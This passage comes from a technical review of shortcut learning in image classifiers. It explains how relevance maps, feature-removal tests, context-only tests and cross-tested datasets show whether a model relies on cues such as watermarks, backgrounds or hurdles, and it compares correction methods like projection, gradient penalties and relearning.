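The networks trained on confounded pictures did much worse once the watermark stopped predicting the animal, so they must have been using it. The balanced networks did about equally well in every test. A map that reveals shortcuts should therefore assign far more relevance to the watermark in the confounded networks than in the balanced ones.

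Clark and colleagues compared five methods that assign a value to every pixel: two variants of LRP, with the settings that had highlighted the horse tag, and Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP. For each map they divided the average relevance in the watermark's area *W* by the average over the whole image *I*, ignoring signs:

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{p \in W} |R_p|}{\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{p \in I} |R_p|}$$

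The ratio was around 2 for test pictures with the watermark and around 1 for those without it, whichever collection the network was trained on. Depending on the method, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the network was trained on confounded or balanced pictures explained only 2% or 3%. The watermark received the most relevance in networks trained only on pictures without it. A simple edge filter, which involves no trained model, also picked out the watermark.

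The researchers then reversed the numerical code for brightness, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, and trained the networks again. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed about as well as before. But Gradient SHAP and one variant of LRP now gave the watermark's area less relevance than the same area without a watermark, while the other variant of LRP still gave it more. The choice of code is unrelated to cats, dogs or watermarks, so this should worry anyone who reads the maps as a record of what a network learned.

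Maps can also miss a classifier's reliance on the absence of a feature. In the confounded collection, a missing watermark was as informative as a present one, since the likelihood ratio for "dog" was 4 with it and 1/4 without it. Yet the maps assigned only average relevance to the area where the watermark would have been. In the boatyard example, most of the harm came from the classifier's response to missing water, which a map could easily miss.

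Even when a map correctly shows that a network uses a watermark, the watermark may not be a shortcut. If a watermark covers part of a dog, a good network may have to detect the watermark to work out what the fur underneath looks like. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor because it carries no information about the label but helps a model remove noise from a feature that does. Clark and colleagues warn that "correcting" a network for using a suppressor could needlessly make it worse.

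The study was limited to one conventional type of network and default settings for the mapping methods. It also ignored signs, which discarded information about whether the watermark counted for or against "dog". The watermark consistently received slightly more relevance in the confounded networks than in the balanced ones, so training had some effect. In the PASCAL study, LRP highlighted the tag for the Fisher vector classifier but not for the network given the same picture. Salience alone can't easily explain that difference, although the two classifiers work very differently. Maps seem useful for finding suspect features, but they are weak evidence that a model relies on them.

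Clustering the maps makes it easier to review many pictures, and it led Lapuschkin and colleagues to the blue bands beside aeroplanes. But a cluster has the same weaknesses as the maps in it. Clark and colleagues computed the pattern that explained the most variation across the maps of watermarked pictures, and the watermark was clearly visible in it for every kind of network. A cluster of tagged horse pictures could likewise form just because tags are conspicuous. How often a strategy recurs also has no bearing on whether it is valid, since the tags, the hurdles and the horse with its rider all formed clusters.

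A map that highlights the right object does not guarantee that the network relies on that object. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and gave networks one of three cues to the label: a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a tint over the whole picture. They tried training methods that reward a network when its maps concentrate on the clothing. These methods raised the share of relevance on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but improved accuracy on pictures with randomly assigned cues by at most 1.6 points on average.

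### Taking the feature out and putting it in

Editing the picture tests more directly whether the model relies on a feature. Lapuschkin and colleagues, for example, cut the tag out of a horse picture and pasted it beside a car. The edit should change only the suspected feature. Since any edit leaves traces, the tester should also make a comparable edit elsewhere, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped random patches of X-rays as well as the markers.

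The edited pictures also have to include unclear objects, especially if the model will often be used on them. In the earlier boat calculation, removing the water changes its likelihood ratio from 9 to 1/9. For a distant boat with object evidence of 1/2, this lowers the model's probability from 0.82 to 0.05. For a sharp hull with object evidence of 1,000, the probability stays above 0.99, so a tester who used only sharp pictures would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the water.

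Finding a correlation in the data can't replace this test. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, note that the word "never" is linked with contradiction in the MNLI sentence pairs, with an odds ratio of 2.86, but that this alone doesn't show that a model trained on them uses the word. Their procedure separates the two questions:

1. A language model looks at texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that can check any text for the pattern.
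2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are linked to a label, and repeat the check on a separate part of the data.
3. The next test uses examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. If the classifier gives the pattern's label more often there than on examples without the pattern, it may be relying on the pattern.
4. A language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning, and another checks the result. The change in the classifier's probability for the pattern's label *y<sub>k</sub>* is

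$$\Delta p = p(y_k \mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p(y_k \mid x)$$

If Δ*p* is reliably negative, removing the pattern makes the classifier less likely to give that label. Of ten patterns in MNLI, the procedure confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar model. On sentiment classification, it found no patterns that the model exploited. As with the horse tag, the same cue was present in the data for both models, and only testing each model could show whether it used the cue.

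This kind of test shows that a model relies on a feature, but not whether it relies on it too much. A boat classifier would test positive for reliance on water whether it gave water reasonable weight or too much.

### The feeder without the hummingbird

You can test whether a model overreacts to a context feature by showing it the context without the object. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a context feature is harmful if it makes the model predict the class when the object is absent, and *Spawrious* uses the same criterion.

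Neuhaus and colleagues use the hummingbird as their main example. About 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training pictures clearly show a bird feeder, and another 15% show part of one. Several classifiers labeled pictures of a feeder with no bird as "hummingbird". They also labeled graffiti as "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves as "koala".

To find such features, the researchers examined the second-to-last layer of a classifier trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input. For each class *k*, they multiplied the activity of each unit in that layer by the weight that the last layer gives it for the class. They then found the main ways in which these products varied across the class's training pictures, a technique called principal component analysis. The class's score for a picture *x* is then a sum of contributions from these components, plus a constant:

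$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}$$

For each of the thousand classes, a person looked at ten components. For each component, they saw the training pictures that activated it most, relevance maps for those pictures, and a picture that the researchers made by starting from plain grey and changing the pixels to increase the component's contribution. They considered a component suspicious if this last picture mostly showed something other than the class object. One component for "hummingbird", for example, responded mainly to feeders. Going through all the classes took about 13 hours. After a second person had checked the results, 322 suspicious components in 230 classes remained.

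The researchers then built a test set, Spurious ImageNet, from 100 of these features. For each feature, they collected 75 real photographs from a much larger collection. Two people had to agree that each photograph contained the feature but not the class object, and at least two of four classifiers had to predict the class anyway. The score for each class is the chance that a classifier assigns the class a higher probability for a picture of the class object than for a picture with only the context feature. A perfect score is 1.

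| Model | Training | Mean score over 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, robust version | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | Larger ImageNet, then 1,000 classes | 0.917 |
| BEiT-L | Larger ImageNet, then 1,000 classes | 0.921 |
| ViT-B | Larger ImageNet only | 0.931 |

These scores don't measure how often classifiers make such mistakes, because the researchers kept only pictures that had already misled at least two of four classifiers. Three of the four were ordinary classifiers rather than the robust ResNet50 used to find the features, so the features were not peculiar to that model.

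A more serious objection is that many of the pictures have no correct label. A classifier has to choose one of a thousand permitted labels, and "bird feeder" isn't among them, so "hummingbird" may be the most sensible guess for a picture of a feeder. The larger ImageNet has classes for feeders and eucalyptus, and models trained on it first did better, although some classes remained strongly affected. The objection is much weaker when the correct label is available and the context overrides an object in plain view. Some of the feeder pictures showed bees, which are on the list, but the classifiers still chose "hummingbird". They also labelled fountains "fireboat" because of the jet of water.

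The criterion also doesn't cover all the harm context can do, so a feature that passes the test can still be harmful. The boatyard classifier misses boats because there is no water around them, and testing it on pictures of water alone wouldn't reveal that.

More recent tests still find that context alone can be enough, and the models that Bersch and colleagues tested sometimes named an object that was missing from the scene. Dembinsky and colleagues compared accuracy on the clothing alone (*A*<sub>FG</sub>) with accuracy on the cue alone (*A*<sub>SC</sub>):

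$$\Phi = A_{\text{FG}} - A_{\text{SC}}$$

The difference for the coloured square was negative in an ordinarily trained network even when the square matched the label in only half the training pictures. The difference for backgrounds and tints became negative only when they matched the label almost perfectly. This suggests that the strength of a cue's correlation with the label is a poor guide to how much a network will rely on that cue, since an easy cue can dominate even when a harder cue with the same correlation has little effect.

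### What a corner of a field gives away

Another test keeps only a small piece of the background. In *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026) trained four common types of network on eight collections of plant pictures, then tested them on 20-by-20-pixel squares from the four corners and the centre of each test picture. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

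| Dataset | Guessing | Whole picture | Small patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 50.0 | 92.2 | 91.1 |
| DeepWeeds | 11.1 | 68.1 | 51.7 |
| OpenSprayer | 50.0 | 93.4 | 70.2 |
| Cassava | 20.0 | 71.3 | 33.6 |
| Sugarcane | 9.1 | 77.5 | 16.9 |
| PlantVillage | 6.7 | 87.5 | 12.9 |
| Oxford 102 Flower | 1.0 | 86.2 | 1.7 |
| PlantDoc | 3.7 | 44.0 | 3.7 |

Accuracy on patches was above guessing in six of the eight datasets. But a network can beat random guessing by always giving the most common label, without using the patch. Dalal and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the four datasets with the largest margins, using equal numbers of pictures from each class. On DeepWeeds, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. On WeedCrop it did so for two of the four networks, and on Cassava the remaining advantage was small and inconsistent. OpenSprayer was the only dataset on which every network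 kept a clear advantage. So fewer than six of these datasets have backgrounds that reveal the label.

A low score is also hard to interpret. The researchers enlarged each patch to the size of a normal input, so the networks received a blurred texture unlike anything in training. The networks may have used the background in whole pictures but failed to recognise it in this form. Training a new classifier on the background alone is a better way to find out whether a dataset's backgrounds predict its labels. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) cites earlier work that did this with eight background pixels from PlantVillage pictures. The resulting model was 49% accurate, compared with 2.6% for guessing. The backgrounds therefore did predict the labels, although the networks trained on whole pictures had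 scored only six points above guessing on the patches.

The patches may contain information about where a plant grows, such as soil colour or the density of the surrounding vegetation. They may equally contain traces of a camera or of the light on the day when somebody photographed all the examples of one class. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish between these two kinds of information. Some patches, particularly those from the centre, may also contain part of the plant.

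Knowing where and how the pictures were taken sometimes helps. PlantVillage shows leaves against fairly uniform backgrounds under controlled conditions, so the corners of its pictures can hardly show habitat. If a corner predicts the label, an artifact is the more likely explanation. For photographs from fields, one way to separate the effect of the place from that of the camera is to photograph the same kinds of plant with the same camera on new farms, and with a different camera on the old farms. If the background patches stop predicting the label only when the camera changes, they contained a camera artifact. If they stop only on new farms, they contained something local to the old ones, which may be habitat or the particular soil of a few fields.

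Looking inside the networks hasn't settled which kind of feature they use. The study of hidden neurons found that textures and edges best described what the neurons responded to in the patches, but soil, blur and image compression all have texture.

### Crossing the context with the label

None of these tests measures how much accuracy a model loses by relying on context. To find that out, one has to test the model on pictures with unusual combinations of object and context and record how often it is right.

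*Spawrious* does this with 152,064 computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings. In one version, nearly all the bulldogs in the training pictures are in a jungle, the dachshunds on mountains and the labradors in snow. In the test pictures, all the bulldogs are on mountains and all the dachshunds in snow. Every training method it tried reached 98% to 99% accuracy on new pictures like the training ones, but an ordinarily trained ResNet50 got 71% of the test pictures right. In another version, two breeds shared two settings in training and swapped them with the other two breeds in testing, and accuracy fell as low as 53%.

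Unfamiliar combinations of dog and background might make any picture harder to classify, so the direction of the errors matters. In the version with the bulldogs in the jungle, the network's most common mistake was to call a dachshund a labrador. The dachshunds were now in the snow, the background that labradors had in training, and general difficulty would not explain why this particular error was the most common.

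Although *Spawrious* states the criterion about context without the object, every picture in its test is supposed to contain a dog. It measures how much accuracy a model loses when the context points to the wrong breed. It is also an extreme test, because the old link between breed and setting disappears completely and the new settings always point elsewhere. In real use, the old link may hold most of the time. To estimate the cost there, one needs the model's accuracy *A*(*y*, *s*) for every combination of label *y* and context *s*, weighted by how common the combination will be:

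$$A_{\text{use}} = \sum_{y,s} P_{\text{use}}(y,s)\, A(y,s)$$

The test pictures supply *A*. They can't supply *P*<sub>use</sub>, which depends on where people will use the model.

### The hurdles again

The hurdles in PASCAL's horse pictures illustrate how these tests fit together. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a cluster of maps that highlighted the hurdles but did not run these tests on them, so the numbers below are invented.

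Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of the horses in pictures with hurdles and 70% of those in pictures without. This 25-point gap doesn't measure how much the classifier relies on the hurdles, because horses in mid-jump may be easier to see. The testers therefore paint out the hurdles and find that the classifier recognises 84% of the same horses. When they instead paint out a similar area of grass, it recognises 94%. The hurdles themselves therefore account for about 10 of the 25 points, and the rest of the gap has some other cause.

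Next they photograph a jumping arena between rounds, with hurdles but no horse. The classifier labels 40% of these pictures "horse". An arena is a better choice than an athletics track because the hurdles on a track look different, so a low score there might only mean that the classifier didn't recognise them. By the criterion of Neuhaus and colleagues, the hurdles are harmful in those 40%, because the classifier could have chosen "no horse".

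The testers could also train a small classifier on the horses' surroundings to see how well those surroundings predict the label. In this collection, they would have to leave out the lower left corner or sort the pictures by source. Otherwise, they could attribute a result to the arena when the photographer's tag produced it.

For the last test, they compare the classifier with another that ignores hurdles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

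| Picture | Uses hurdles | Ignores hurdles |
|---|---|---|
| Horse with hurdle | 95 | 86 |
| Horse without hurdle | 70 | 76 |
| Hurdle without horse | 60 | 94 |
| Neither | 98 | 96 |

The measurements so far don't depend on what the classifier is for, so they would be the same for a farmer and a picture editor. But each classifier does better in two rows of the table, and we can't decide how much each row should count without stating the intended use. The next table lists the shares of the four kinds of picture for three possible users, in the same order as before.

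| User | Shares of the four kinds (%) | Accuracy using hurdles (%) | Accuracy ignoring hurdles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive of a jumping event | 40, 10, 5, 45 | 92 | 90 |
| Farm | 0, 50, 0, 50 | 84 | 86 |
| Agency covering all sports | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 81 | 88 |

The hurdles are useful evidence for the archive but a harmful shortcut for the sports agency. On the farm, the classifier that uses hurdles does slightly worse than the one that doesn't, even though there are no hurdles there.

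Accuracy may also be the wrong measure. If the farm uses the classifier to notice horses that have escaped onto a road, missing one is far worse than a false alarm. Someone who wants to know whether a machine has learned what horses look like would reject the hurdles even for the archive, where they help. No further test could show that this person is mistaken, because the disagreement is about what the classifier is for.

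### An order for the tests

The purpose is best written down before the testing starts, when nobody can yet adjust it to suit the results. A workable order is:

1. **State the use.** Say what the model should predict, where, for whom, what that person already knows, and which errors matter most. This establishes the standard for judging the feature.
2. **Collect suspects.** Look at relevance maps, cluster them, and ask people who know how the pictures were made. This establishes only which features deserve a test.
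3. **Check the data.** Measure how well the feature predicts the label on its own, with equal numbers from each class, and trace where the link comes from. This establishes that the data offer the cue, and may show whether it is an artifact.
4. **Remove and insert the feature.** Include unclear objects and make comparable edits elsewhere. This establishes whether the model relies on the feature. For something that can't be edited out, such as a patient's age, shortcut testing can take the place of this step.
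5. **Show the context without the object.** Use pictures for which a correct answer is available. This establishes whether the feature can trigger the class by itself.
6. **Cross the feature with the label.** Measure accuracy for every combination and weight the results by the use stated in step 1. This establishes what reliance on the feature costs or gains in that use.

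## Whether to remove a context feature, keep it or use it conditionally

Once the makers of a classifier know how much a feature helps or hurts in use, they can stop the model from using it, leave it alone, or let its influence depend on the circumstances. In the invented hurdle example, ignoring the hurdles helped the sports agency but hurt the archive, so wrongly removing a feature and wrongly keeping it can both reduce accuracy. Removal methods also have drawbacks, even when removal is the right choice.

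### Two ways to take out an artifact

The simplest remedy for the horse tag is to delete the tagged pictures and retrain, but that would remove a fifth of the horse pictures. Anders and colleagues developed two methods that keep the pictures and start from a trained network.

Both methods need a description of the artifact. Sometimes the researchers could cut a watermark out of a picture. For less uniform artifacts, they used the activations of one layer of the network, the list of numbers *a* that the layer computes for each picture. They trained a linear classifier on these activations to distinguish pictures with the artifact from pictures without it. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction *v* that represents the artifact. All the pictures came from a single class, because with several classes the direction might partly separate horses from other things.

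The first method, projection, resets every picture's position along that direction:

$$a' = a - v\,v^{\top}(a - z)$$

Here *z* is the average activation for pictures without the artifact. If a picture's activation along *v* is 7 and the average for clean pictures is 2, the projection changes the 7 to 2 and leaves everything at right angles to *v* unchanged. The rest of the network then runs as before, with no further training.

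The second method adds the artifact to pictures of every class and continues training. If a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag, developers can add it to a fifth of the pictures in every other class, which brings the tag's likelihood ratio to 1. Anders and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, after colouring 20% of the examples of one digit. Some networks relied on the colour so heavily that they classified only 10% of the test digits correctly when all of them were coloured. After further training with a fifth of all the digits coloured, the networks did almost as well on fully coloured test sets as on ordinary ones, where they scored about 99%.

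Projection is much faster, but Anders and colleagues point out that it only suppresses the artifact and doesn't let the network learn anything in its place. If the tag kept a classifier from learning what horses look like, the classifier's evidence about horses will be just as weak after projection.

### Plasters and shirt collars

Anders and colleagues also tried projection on a network that sorts photographs of skin into nine classes. Colourful sticking plasters appear in some training photographs, but only in those of harmless moles. A network that uses a plaster as a sign of a harmless mole could miss a cancer in a patient wearing one.

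When the researchers added the plaster direction to the activations in a late layer, the network's average probability for the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.11, and its average probability for "harmless mole" rose from 0.51 to 0.94. Projection brought the two figures back to about 0.96 and 0.52.

This test is partly circular, because the projection removes the same direction that the researchers had added. They also ran the test on the training pictures, because the collection's official test set had no labels. Relevance maps for a few real pictures with plasters provide some independent support, since relevance moved from the plaster to the mole. But when the researchers applied the projection in an earlier layer, the mole often lost relevance too, even though the probabilities recovered just as well. So good recovery in this test doesn't guarantee that the method removed only the plaster.

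Shirt collars were harder to remove. In a collection of faces, collars were common among men and rare among women, and a network that labelled faces as male or female used them. Adding the collar direction lowered the average probability of "female" from 0.49 to 0.06, but projection then raised it to 0.60, well above its original value. The direction seems to have included other features that often appear with collars, such as uncovered ears.

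The projection corrected 8.4% of the network's errors on men and 3.1% of its errors on women, but it also introduced errors in 0.4% of the men and 0.9% of the women the network had classified correctly. Because the network was already 94% accurate, it had many more correct answers than errors. If men and women were equally common and equally hard to classify, the projection would correct three or four errors per 1,000 faces and introduce about six.

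Someone who cares mainly about accuracy would leave this network unchanged, but a person who objects to judging women by their clothes might accept lower accuracy. However, the projection doesn't clearly prevent such judgments. Anders and colleagues learned the direction from pictures of men, and in some pictures of women the projection left the collar's relevance in place and suppressed that of the eyes and hairline instead.

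### Corrections with eight pictures to learn from

Such methods usually need examples that break the misleading link, and these are often scarce. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five corrections when few such examples were available. They used nine versions of five datasets, including faces, tissue slides and artificial squares. In eight of the nine versions, they had 800 pictures for training and 200 validation pictures for choosing settings. The rarest combinations of label and context feature had only eight training pictures and two validation pictures.

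The table shows accuracy in per cent. Each figure is this report's average of Delzer and Bender's results over the nine versions. The first figure weights the four combinations of label and feature equally, and the second is for whichever combination had the lowest accuracy. All methods except the last received correct information about which pictures had the feature.

| Correction | What it does | Average of the four groups | Worst group |
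|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 64.7 | 22.3 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | 68.8 | 35.8 |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | Trains further, with most weight on the groups that do badly | 71.3 | 48.4 |
| Projection | Resets the feature's direction, then trains the later layers further | 75.2 | 47.9 |
| Gradient penalty | Penalises the network for reacting to the feature's direction | 78.9 | 60.5 |
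| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | Adds altered pictures to the training set | 84.1 | 63.4 |

The gradient penalty uses the same direction *v* as projection. It adds to the ordinary training loss a term that is large when a small step along *v* changes the network's output *f*:

$$L = L_{\text{ordinary}} + \lambda\left(\nabla_a f(a) \cdot v\right)^2$$

The top-ranked method uses a program that alters each picture slightly until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then checks the altered picture. If the program turned a frown into a smile, the new answer is right and the method discards the picture. If the program only made a watermark darker, the method adds the picture to the training set with its old label, which supplies one of the missing combinations.

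The ranking probably overstates this method's lead. The method is meant to have a human expert as its teacher, but the experiment used a network trained on a balanced version of the data, which none of the other methods could use. Bender is also one of the method's inventors. Deep feature reweighting was at a disadvantage because its inventors recommend retraining on new pictures, but it had to reuse pictures that the network had usually learned to classify perfectly. All the results come from one fairly small type of network trained from scratch, so the ranking could be different for large pretrained models.

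No correction method was best in every test. On one version of the tissue slides, the top-ranked method left average group accuracy unchanged at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while simple reweighting raised the average to 81.8% and worst-group accuracy to 60.5%. Delzer and Bender looked at the altered slides and couldn't tell what had gone wrong, because judging them requires a pathologist.

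The other methods depend on knowing which pictures contain the feature. Delzer and Bender tried to identify them by clustering relevance maps, but got usable groups for only five of the nine versions. For one set of faces, a group that should have had ten pictures had 30, and only about six of them belonged there. Among the tissue slides, the clustering picked out a black bar across some images instead of the difference in colour between hospitals. When the gradient penalty used labels from clustering, the classifier for ovarian follicles did worse than with no correction.

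Choosing the settings was just as difficult. If there are only two validation pictures from a rare group, a model that gets half of that group right has a one in four chance of getting both pictures right. Among 20 such models with independent results, at least one will almost certainly look perfect. In one set of faces, projecting after the first layer did better on the validation pictures, but projecting after the sixth did better on the test pictures. The problem was worst for methods with many settings to tune, such as the gradient penalty.

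Weighting the four groups equally also assumes that the feature's link to the label will disappear, because it treats rare combinations as if they were as common as the others. That assumption is less obviously right for the follicles, where the task is to tell resting follicles from growing ones. Delzer and Bender count size as the misleading feature because the correct criterion is the number of cell layers. But growing follicles are larger on the whole, and a rule based only on size would be right for 82% of the collection. A laboratory whose follicles have the same mix of sizes as the collection could lose accuracy by adopting the model with the best group average.

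### When removal hurts clean pictures

Projection changes every picture, including those without the artifact. This does no harm if clean pictures hardly differ along *v*. But if the direction for "plaster" also carries some information about skin colour, projection erases that information from every patient's picture. Delzer and Bender add that projection removes a feature for all classes, even though the feature can mislead the network about one class and be good evidence for another. Removing water, for instance, would also remove evidence for the label "lake". Erasing word overlap from a language model worsened its answers on the sentence pairs that the correction was supposed to help.

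In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) propose suppressing a feature only when a chosen condition holds, such as the network detecting the artifact. They tested this with projection and found that the reactive version performed better on clean pictures than the ordinary version, which harmed performance on them. They suggest that later versions could use finer conditions, such as how much relevance the artifact has in a given picture.

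A simple calculation shows when this is worthwhile. Let *d* be the share of pictures with the artifact, *g* the gain in accuracy from correcting them, and *l* the loss from needlessly correcting a clean picture. A detector finds a share *h* of the artifacts and raises a false alarm on a share *f* of the clean pictures. The changes in overall accuracy are

$$\Delta_{\text{blanket}} = d\,g - (1-d)\,l \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{reactive}} = d\,h\,g - (1-d)\,f\,l$$

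Suppose that 1% of pictures have the artifact, and that correction raises accuracy on those pictures by 40 points and lowers it on clean pictures by 1 point. Blanket projection then lowers overall accuracy by about 0.6 points. The reactive version raises it by about 0.3 points if its detector finds 90% of the artifacts and wrongly flags 5% of clean pictures. If half the pictures had the artifact, the blanket version would do slightly better, because the detector's misses would lower accuracy more than the needless corrections would.

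*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023) used a variant of ImageNet with added watermarks and found that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. This can happen when several easy cues predict the same label. A boat classifier that can no longer use water may come to rely on the horizon or open sky, and the model would still pass a test that changes only the water. After a correction, developers therefore need to repeat the tests for the other suspected features.

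### Relearning what the water means

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) describes an alternative to keeping or removing a feature that should be weighted differently in each place. The model first classifies pictures from a new place using only its stable features. It then uses those predictions as labels to learn what the unstable features mean there, so nobody has to label the new pictures.

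For boats, the stable feature could be the hull. Suppose a hull detector fires for a share *α* = 0.80 of boats and a share *β* = 0.20 of other things, wherever it is used. If *q* is the share of pictures with water in which it fires, the share *p* of those pictures that really show a boat is

$$p = \frac{q - \beta}{\alpha - \beta}$$

In the hypothetical lakeside town, boats are in half the pictures, and water appears in 75% of the pictures with boats and 25% of those without. The detector fires in 65% of the pictures with water. The formula corrects for the detector's mistakes and gives (0.65 − 0.20)/0.60 = 0.75, which is the true share of water pictures that contain boats. Using the 65% directly would understate the value of water as evidence. The town's own likelihood ratio of 3 for water can then replace the 9 from training.

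The method requires the stable feature to be informative, with known error rates that stay the same in the new place. If the detector fired for 55% of boats and 45% of other things, the formula would divide by 0.10, so a five-point sampling error in *q* would become a 50-point error in *p*. The method also requires the stable and unstable features to be independent given the label.

The second condition probably fails for real boats, because boats on water tend to be farther away. Suppose the detector finds 75% of the town's boats on water and 95% of those ashore, which still averages 80%. It then fires in 61% of the pictures with water, and the formula gives 0.69 instead of 0.75. The estimated likelihood ratio is 2.2, which is below the true value of 3 but much closer to it than the 9 from training.

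### Three policies for the boat classifier

The same hull detector allows a rough comparison of the three policies. Half the pictures from the photo library, the boatyard and the harbour show boats. As before, water indicates the right answer in 90% of the library's pictures and is no evidence either way in the other two places. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, assuming that relearning works perfectly.

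| Place | Keep water as learned | Remove it | Relearn its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo library | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| Boatyard | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Harbour | 50 | 80 | 80 |

Keeping the water does so badly in the last two places because its learned ratio of 9 always outweighs the hull's ratio of 4, so the classifier answers "boat" exactly when it sees water. Removing the water lowers the library's score by ten points but is the right choice for the other two. In this example, relearning is never worse than keeping or removing the water.

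In the lakeside town, keeping the water feature would give 75% correct answers, while either removing it or relearning it would give 80%. Relearning would produce better probabilities than removal. When the hull detector fires, the relearned classifier gives 0.92 if there is water and 0.57 if there isn't, whereas a classifier without the water feature gives 0.80 in both cases. The difference matters to someone who checks the doubtful pictures by hand.

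Relearning isn't always necessary. If the makers know which customer has which camera, they can use the water feature for the library and switch it off for the harbour and the boatyard. This is safer than a rule that suppresses the feature whenever water is visible. Such a rule would remove useful evidence for the library. It would help at the harbour but not in the boatyard, where the errors come from the classifier's response to missing water.

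In the harbour example, the choice depends heavily on which errors matter. If only one frame in ten has a boat, the relearned classifier also learns how rare boats are. The odds of a boat are 4/9 even when the hull detector fires, so the classifier answers "no boat" to every frame and is right 90% of the time. A harbour master who wants to know when boats arrive would be better off with the classifier that ignores water, even though it is only 80% accurate.

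Relearning also doesn't separate legitimate features from illegitimate ones. In a hospital that runs its network on every X-ray, relearning would give heavy weight to chest drains, a feature the makers should remove even though the correlation holds. Likewise, someone who wants a classifier to recognise boats by their own appearance should remove the water feature even in the photo library and accept the loss of ten points.
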